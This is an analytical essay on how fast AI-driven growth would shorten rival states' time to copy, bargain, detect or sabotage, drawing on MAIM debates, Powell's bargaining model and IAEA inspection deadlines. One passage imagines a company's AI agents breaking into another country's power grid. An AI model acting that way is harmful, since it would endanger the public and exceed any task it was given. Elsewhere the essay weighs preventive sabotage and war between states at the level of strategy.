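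A lag of the same number of months matters more when progress is faster. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently a co-author of the MAIM proposal, makes this point about an intelligence explosion. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be, for three of the lags above, if whatever the rival is copying doubled at a constant rate.

| Leader's doubling time | 3-month lag | 7-month lag | 14-month lag |
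|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |

A rival that could tolerate a leader twice as strong needs a copying delay no longer than one doubling time. With today's seven-month lag, it would be within that limit if AI capability doubled every year but not if it doubled every six months. The gap narrows only if the follower learns to copy faster or the leader slows down. If the leader's doubling time lengthened from six months to two years, the disadvantage from a seven-month lag would shrink from 2.2-fold to 1.2-fold.

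Forethought describes how the leader could avoid losing its advantage like this. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's energy could keep its advantage after its technology stopped improving. A rival that planned to catch up once the leader slowed down would then be too late.

The copying delay also depends on what the rival has to copy. A trained AI model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage cites RAND experts who believe that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out skilled state attackers.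 But a stolen model still needs chips to run. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power may leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips could run roughly a fifth as many copies.

Factories take longest to copy. If the leader's output doubled every year, a rival that stole the design of a robot factory and took two years to build it would be a factor of four behind. Better AI might shorten that delay, but the leader could use the same AI to build faster too. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes some analysts who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and others who think catching up will become slower and costlier. The recent lags come from a period of fairly steady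 progress, so they support the first view only while progress stays steady.

Successful copying also makes the other responses less necessary. Delaney points out that if China can still steal models late in an intelligence explosion, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and China would have no need to attack.

### Bargaining with a country that will soon be stronger

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained why they may still fail to reach one, even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. A country that expects to become much stronger can promise its rival a generous share of the gains, but once it is stronger, it can break the promise and demand new terms. The rival knows this in advance, so it may prefer to fight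 while it still has a good chance of winning.

In a simplified version that ignores any preference for present over future gains, the declining country prefers war if

p − p′ > c

where p is its chance of winning now, p′ is its chance when the two sides next negotiate, and c is the combined cost of the war to both sides as a share of what they are fighting over. The left side depends on how much power shifts between one deal and the next, so a fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one of the same total size.

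Suppose that two countries start level, that each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, and that each would lose the equivalent of 20% of the stakes by fighting. The rival starts with a 50% chance and would prefer war if that were about to fall below 30%, which happens when the leader has grown 2.3-fold, or about 1.2 doublings. For this to happen between one deal and the next, the leader's output would have to double in less than ten months if the two sides renegotiated every year, or in less than five if they renegotiated every six months. With slower growth, the rival loses less from each new deal than it would from a war, even though over a decade it may lose far more than it would have by fighting at the start.

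The detection lag would also make the rival overestimate its chance of winning. Suppose the two countries had equal output a year ago, the leader's output doubles every six months, and the rival relies on year-old figures. The rival would believe the two were still level when the leader was already four times as large. It would expect a 50% chance of winning when its real chance was 20%. The leader would offer terms based on the 20% figure, and the rival would reject them as unfair. Powell's argument doesn't depend on this mistake, but explosive growth would make the mistake much more likely.

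Nuclear weapons greatly raise c. The rival in the illustration starts with a 50% chance of winning and can't lose more than that, so a war that cost more than half the stakes would never be worth starting. James Fearon, whose 1995 work on bargaining and war Powell built on, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to change this. The leader would have to find and destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, without a rehearsal, while the rival added decoys and hid weapons in new places. In Fearon's example, even a leader with a superb arms industry couldn't safely conquer North Korea. On this view, losing the economic race would be far less dangerous for a nuclear state than the MAIM debate assumes, and the point of no return for its survival might never come. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally wouldn't have this protection.

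Fearon may be wrong about the technology, and even if he is right, rivals may not share his confidence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Karl Mueller, in another paper in the RAND volume, stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whatever its true capabilities.

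Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do in advance that would still bind it once it was far ahead, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. He suggests that the country could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of any AI without that rule. But the United States might not accept such a limit, and China would have to trust that the rule existed and would hold.

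An agreement to grow more slowly avoids some of this difficulty, because it prevents the shift in power instead of relying on promises of good behaviour afterwards. It would still have to be verifiable, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND volume that military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets. Negotiators would also have to finish in time. If output doubled every nine months, a year of talks would use up more than the 1.2 doublings in the illustration above.

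### When the rival can't see the growth

In Powell's argument, power shifts whatever anyone does. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's "Known Unknowns" (2014) considers a country that chooses whether to build up its strength. If its rival can see the build-up, war is unlikely, because the rival tolerates a shift too small to justify a war and the country decides against one large enough to provoke an attack. War becomes possible when the rival can't see clearly, since the country may gamble on finishing in secret and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. The paper applies this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Washington justified by weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

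An AI surge would fit their conditions well, particularly if it began with better algorithms, which outsiders can hardly observe. A longer detection lag or a shorter doubling time lets the leader complete more doublings before the rival gets reliable evidence. That makes a secret surge more rewarding for the leader and more frightening for a rival that only suspects one.

The table extends the earlier illustration by showing how sure the rival would have to be of a secret surge before it attacked. The rival attacks if the probability of a surge, multiplied by the fall in its own chance of winning, exceeds the losses from the war.

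| Doublings before reliable evidence | Fall in rival's chance of winning | Certainty needed if war costs 5% of the stakes | Certainty needed if war costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9 points | 58% | Never attacks |
| 1 | 17 points | 30% | Never attacks |
| 2 | 30 points | 17% | 67% |
| 4 | 44 points | 11% | 45% |

With a one-year detection lag, these rows correspond to doubling times of two years, one year, six months and three months. A rival that would never attack over a suspected doubling time of one year could therefore attack over a suspected doubling time of three months, even if it thought the suspicion was probably wrong. Its attacks would also be mistaken more often, because the threshold for attacking is lower. The figures depend on the assumption that output determines who wins, which Fearon rejects for nuclear states.

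### Would there be time for sabotage?

A rival might see sabotage short of war as a less dangerous option. MAIM depends on such sabotage, and its advocates and critics disagree about whether a rival could carry it out before a bid for dominance succeeded.

Hendrycks, who co-wrote the original proposal, and Khoja want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely. They say it would take months to years to produce superintelligence under most projections, leaving rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. They also argue that rivals could discover it, because security at most AI laboratories is lax. If an intelligence explosion turned out to be faster, they propose that states agree on earlier limits and ways to verify compliance.

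David Abecassis is less confident about the timing. His *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes fully automated research as the last possible moment to react. The same AI system that writes ordinary software could begin improving itself with little outward change, so the rival would need a speed and quality of monitoring that "seems practically unattainable". Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Its advocates expect the threat of sabotage to make states open their laboratories to inspection, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs those inspections to detect.

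The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate how long an intelligence explosion would last, while Abecassis worries about how much of that time would pass before a rival recognised it. Based on past government decisions, a prepared measure has a total lag of one to 18 months. If sabotage takes about as long, it would come too late for an intelligence explosion that lasted a few weeks and in time for one that lasted two years. For one that lasted six months or a year, the outcome would depend mostly on how quickly the rival found out. An estimate of "months to years" therefore includes cases where sabotage would come in time and cases where it would not.

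Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on observability, expects progress to come in spurts that could leave almost no time for detection. A government that suspected a breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once, and fear that its rival would strike first would push it towards attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances could cause early or mistaken escalation, but they say the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM.

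One proposal is an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that shows the leader how seriously its rival takes the threat and gives it a chance to stop. If the ladder had four steps and the rival waited a month after each one to see whether the leader backed down, it would take four months. The rival would have time for that in an intelligence explosion lasting two years, but not in one lasting three months. A rival in a hurry would skip the early steps, which are meant to prevent a war.

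Delaney, who earlier criticised MAIM with Wildeford, thinks a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American lead. A faster one could take China by surprise, and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage or force, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its advocates describe. The estimates are one person's judgments, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight back.

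Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND had criticised the idea of threatening sabotage earlier, in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage". Mazarr summarises their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They also argue that a threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before the attack, it could block it. Because there is no obvious threshold for action, they warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

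Mazarr now adds that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. He expects many of the advantages to take years to appear, since scientists must check discoveries and factories must make the products. This is a good reason to expect rivals to have longer to respond to gains in conventional military power, but a weaker one for dangers that come from software alone. Even many small steps can pass quickly if each takes only days.

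Even timely sabotage might only delay the leader. Abecassis thinks developers could restore earlier versions of their models and continue. In the simulated crises he has watched, both sides routinely sabotaged each other and kept advancing, but more slowly. Delaney counts a delay of six months or more as success. Any delay gives a rival that much more time to respond. If output doubled every year and a four-year industrial build-up would otherwise finish a year late, a six-month delay would make up half the shortfall. The gain would be smaller if the leader's retaliation also slowed the rival's build-up.

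### Acting early on weak evidence

A government with less time to respond can wait for less evidence. In the earlier example of an alarm based on quarterly data, one positive reading meant a 16% chance that the surge was real, two in a row meant 62% and three meant 94%. A government with seven months to spare could wait for all three. With four months it could wait for two, and with one month it would have to decide after the first.

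Whether the rival would then act depends on the response. One reading is enough to justify cheap, reversible measures, but an attack requires more certainty for some officials than for others. By the earlier thresholds, officials who thought a needless attack ten times as harmful as being outgrown would run out of time before they were sure enough, and would have to either attack anyway or do nothing. Officials who thought the reverse would attack on the first reading. Having little time therefore makes an attack on weak evidence much more likely from governments that already believe the leader could destroy them, and makes little difference to the rest.

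According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on preventive action, uncertainty about AGI might put leaders under especially strong pressure to act early, or it might make them reluctant to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash try to identify what would lead a state to attack or hold back, including whether it would be fighting to keep the advantages of AGI or to deny them to others.

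Leaders do not yet act as if they have little time. Mazarr sees no sign that either Washington or Beijing expects a sudden shift, and reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. Delaney says that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This makes an early attack less likely for now. But a government that dismissed the danger for years and then changed its mind would have lost most of its time to respond, and would have the strongest reasons to act on whatever evidence it had.

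The window also affects whether an attack is worth making. Once the leader has passed the point of no return, sabotage can't stop it, and an attack would bring only retaliation. The rival is therefore most tempted to attack shortly before that point. Since it can only estimate when that point will come, a cautious government might give up too early, and a frightened one might attack while it still had plenty of time.

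### Should the leader hide its growth?

A leader that wants to outgrow the world has strong reasons for secrecy, which would slow copying and lengthen its rivals' detection lag, giving it more doublings before they react. Wildeford and Delaney describe a version of this strategy in which the United States would conceal how far its AI had advanced, protect its laboratories and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM with no clear agreement on what would trigger sabotage.

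Secrecy also makes rivals more suspicious of a leader that isn't trying to dominate anyone, because a laboratory that hides its work only to protect trade secrets looks the same from outside as one preparing a bid for power. In the table above, a rival facing a war with losses equal to 20% of the stakes would not attack if it expected reliable evidence after one doubling. If secrecy delayed that evidence to four doublings, the rival would attack at 45% suspicion.

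Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI, when states can't judge each other's progress. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. She would therefore prefer faster development that rivals could follow through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is dangerous, because companies in a race cut corners on safety.

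Kreps's proposal would shorten both the doubling time and the detection lag. If both halved, the leader would complete as many doublings before its rivals noticed, and they would then have less time to decide and act. Faster development helps rivals only if it also gives them much better visibility. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and assumes that governments will have moderately good visibility, so her argument is weaker for a surge that begins inside a closed laboratory within a few years.

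A leader could publish figures on its computing power and electricity use, which would help rivals judge its growth but give little help to anyone trying to copy its methods. The figures wouldn't reflect progress in algorithms, though, and Brundage warns that outside signs alone probably can't show whether computers are doing civilian or military work.

The leader could also calm a nervous rival by making an attack pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks, without slowing its progress. Mazarr would combine similar protection with a formal promise not to attack Chinese AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja object to heavy protection because a rival could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. If only the leader were safe from sabotage,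 its rival would lose one of its few quick responses and have more reason to act before the protection was complete. Resilience on both sides avoids that problem, but a rival facing real explosive growth would then have only copying, bargaining and its nuclear weapons to fall back on.

Openness works best for a leader that is growing slowly enough for its rivals to accept. If its output were doubling every three months, accurate figures would confirm its rivals' worst fears and could lead them to attack sooner. Debs and Monteiro argue that visibility prevents war mainly by deterring countries from starting a threatening build-up that they expect a rival to see. A leader that publishes its growth rate must therefore also be willing to slow down.

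## Can the delay be shortened?

Governments could shorten the delay, but the AI reporting laws passed so far would barely help a foreign rival, because they cover accidents and individual models rather than growth. Agreeing on a response in advance or slowing the growth would save more time. Governments already run an inspection system for nuclear material based on a similar comparison between how long detection takes and how quickly the threat could develop.

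### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their civilian nuclear material out of bombs. Its deadlines start from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency assumes that the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the weapon. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) says that inspectors should detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of material within roughly that time, and gives these figures:

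| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may accept longer deadlines once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. The newer edition of its glossary, IAEA (2022), defines detection time as the time available to detect a step towards a weapon. Inspectors still use the one-month goal. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran of this goal and said that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

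The goals have been criticized as both too long and too short. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers seven to ten days a realistic conversion time, since American scientists in 1945 made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state could therefore finish the parts weeks before a one-month deadline. But he also argues that a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, because the agency's staff would not have time to report to its board, or the board to the UN Security Council. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

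The IAEA's goals limit only the detection lag. On 12 June 2025 its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. About 15 months later, in September 2026, the board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. An economy that doubled every six months would have grown more than fivefold in that time. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the board's finding, without waiting for the Council.

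### A reporting rule for growth

A nuclear deadline can be a fixed number of months because converting a given amount of plutonium will take about as long next year as it does today. For a surge, the time available depends on the growth rate. A surge with a doubling time of T months takes T × log₂(D/d) months to grow from its visible size, d, to the point of no return, D, and reporting, deciding and acting must all fit into that time.

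Suppose a government receives a report every R months and each one takes P months to compile. A surge that becomes visible just after one report's cut-off date has to wait R months for the next. If officials want n readings in a row before they believe it, they wait n × R + P months. The response is in time if

n × R + P + decision lag + action lag ≤ T × log₂(D/d)

With three readings, and three doublings between d and D, this simplifies to

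R ≤ T − (P + decision lag + action lag) / 3

The reporting interval must therefore be shorter than the doubling time by at least a third of the other delays combined. The table gives the longest workable interval, assuming that a report takes one month to compile and that deciding and acting take two months for a prepared order, 12 for a new policy and 36 for building rival industry.

| Doubling time | Prepared order | New policy | Building rival industry |
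|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 19 months | 15.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 7.7 months | Too late |
| 6 months | 5 months | 1.7 months | Too late |
| 3 months | 2 months | Too late | Too late |

These intervals leave no margin for error, so a cautious government would want more frequent reports. With a six-month doubling time, a government that had to make a new policy would need at least three or four reports per doubling, which quarterly GDP can't provide. In the cases marked "too late" in the table, even continuous reporting wouldn't help. Cochran's objection applies to growth as well: faster detection helps little if the response takes longer than the time available.

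Measurement error is less of a problem for tracking economic growth than for tracking plutonium. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, consider a plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1%, inspectors could not be 95% sure of noticing a loss of 246 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 30 bombs. In an economy that doubles every year, a 1% error in measuring output equals only about five days of growth. But a single secret AI model could be dangerous whatever the size of the economy, just as one bomb's worth of plutonium is dangerous however much the plant handles, and a good estimate of total output would not reveal the model.

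### Do AI laws report growth?

Several governments now require AI developers to report to them, often quickly. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | A model that passes 10^25 training calculations, or will | 2 weeks |
| EU AI Act, incidents | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) |
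| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| California SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Normally every 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The deadlines are short enough, since even output that doubled every three months would grow by only about 12% in 15 days and 2% in 72 hours. But the deadlines for incidents start only when the company learns of one, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach. More importantly, a laboratory or factory can double its output without any incident.

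The EU's notification rule comes closest to measuring growth, because it produces a dated record of large models. But the threshold is fixed, so a model a hundred times above it triggers the same notice as one just over it. Developers must also document how much computation they used, which would let the European Commission track the size of training runs, but it would learn little from this about better algorithms, robots or factories. California's quarterly summaries could include how much research AI systems do inside a company, but the law doesn't require a figure. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but twelve months is longer than any interval in the table for an economy that doubles in a year or less.

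A foreign rival would see little of this. California keeps the reports it receives confidential and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The European Commission publishes a list of the most powerful models but protects trade secrets. The EU is a partial exception because its officials receive notices about American models sold in Europe. China receives none, so it would have to rely on leaks, spies or the published summaries.

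### Outsiders and indices inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month six technology companies also accepted outside auditors in a White House accord that has no legal force.

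Embedded evaluators would cut the detection lag for models that a company has not released. METR's investigation at Anthropic, for example, found faster progress than public models had shown. The time saved would depend on how long companies keep models internal. If a company used a model internally for four months before release, an evaluator could report it four months sooner, during which an economy that doubled every six months would grow by almost 60%. However, more people would know the company's secrets. A company can limit this by controlling what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted part of METR's analysis, but outsiders then learn less. A rival government would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings or report to it.

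A company can also publish its own figures. Anthropic reported in mid-September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Any government could read the August figure within weeks. If the share started at exactly 1%, it doubled about every five and a half weeks. But the share can't exceed 100%, so it could double fewer than two more times, and the index could not show any acceleration after that. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

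### Inspectors, secrets and targets

On-site inspection would let a rival collect evidence itself. If inspectors counted the chips in a country's data centres every month, a stock that doubled every seven months would grow by about 10% between counts. But the time each count takes limits how often inspectors can repeat it. Kuperman and colleagues note that a full stocktake of a large nuclear plant takes about a week, which makes weekly stocktakes impractical. Inspectors who counted chips would also miss improvements in algorithms.

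States worry that inspectors will take their secrets. Kuperman and colleagues report that in 2004 Brazil hid large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, though it reached an agreement on visits later that year. In May 2025 two inspectors at Iran's Fordow site took pages of design information back to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages within two weeks, called the removal an oversight and said no breach of confidentiality had occurred, but Iran barred both inspectors.

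They may also fear that inspections help an enemy choose targets. Military action followed IAEA findings on Iran twice in 18 months, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. If a rival were openly considering sabotage, as MAIM proposes, an AI leader would have similar reason to refuse inspectors.

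Inspectors can also lose access just when a rival most needs their information. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. By November 2026 it had been unable for more than a year to verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A government that relied on inspections would need satellites and other sources ready in case inspections stopped. It could treat a sudden refusal of access as a warning, but a country might refuse either because it was building something or because it expected an attack.

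### The US-China channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

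A direct line between two governments could save hours in working out whether an AI incident, such as a company's agents breaking into the other country's power grid, is an accident or an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, which is why Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963. A direct line would not help either government detect growth sooner unless they agreed to report that as well.

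The details were still unsettled in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the agreement defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi had called for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

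A channel between rival governments would leak few secrets, since each side chooses what to say. But that would also let a government hide a surge by offering false reassurance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so the two sides may have no way to check each other's claims.

### Faster analysis by AI

AI could shorten the analysis step by reading satellite images, trade records and company filings as they arrive. Epoch AI's last update came eleven weeks after its newest image of Horinger, so faster analysis might save up to eleven weeks, although some of that gap may reflect a lack of new images rather than slow analysis.

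A system that checks more things also raises more false alarms. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm in its accounting tests at 5% or less. An AI system that checked 1,000 factories and data centres every week with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms a week. To raise only one, it would need a rate of 0.1%, and it would then miss more real changes unless its evidence also improved. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

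### Responses agreed in advance

A government can cut its decision lag by deciding in advance what it will do if a measure passes a set level. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked partly like this. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the agreement, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The IAEA board took 15 months to refer the same dispute to the Security Council.

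The mechanism shortened the delay only once someone chose to use it. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, and the Europeans waited about six years to use the mechanism. Using it also set back inspections. Iran had just agreed with the IAEA on how they could resume, but stopped carrying out that agreement after the sanctions returned, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

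Governments could set thresholds for electricity use, chip stocks or the share of AI research that AI systems lead, and respond to a surge when one is crossed. If officials drafted the measures and obtained the legal powers beforehand, a response that would have taken years as a new policy could take days or months as a prepared order. That would save more time than any improvement in reporting considered here, but it would also make mistakes easier, since most alarms based on a single reading were false in the earlier illustration. Automatic responses are therefore safest when they cause little disruption and can be reversed, as with emergency talks. A leader that knew the threshold could also keep the measured quantity just below it.

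### Slowing the growth itself

A longer doubling time gives every response more time. With three doublings between d and D, each month added to the doubling time adds three months to the window. If the doubling time rose from six months to nine, a policy with an 18-month lag would have nine months to spare instead of none. By comparison, a two-week pause adds only two weeks to the window.

In his essay, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate on it globally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Shortly before, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. Companies had also begun to pause some work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. After another incident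 in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses followed security failures and were meant to make the systems safer, so any extra time they gave rival governments was a side effect.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump said that the United States would not slow down AI. The main difficulty is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Countries face the same problem. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a long American pause could erase that lead. China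 would welcome such a pause, but an American government probably wouldn't accept one unless China slowed down too.

A joint slowdown would depend on each side being able to tell whether the other was complying. Suppose two countries with equal output agreed to a doubling time of two years, and one secretly kept doubling every six months. If the other took a year to find out, the cheater would by then be producing 2.8 times as much. If it took three months, the cheater would be producing 1.3 times as much.
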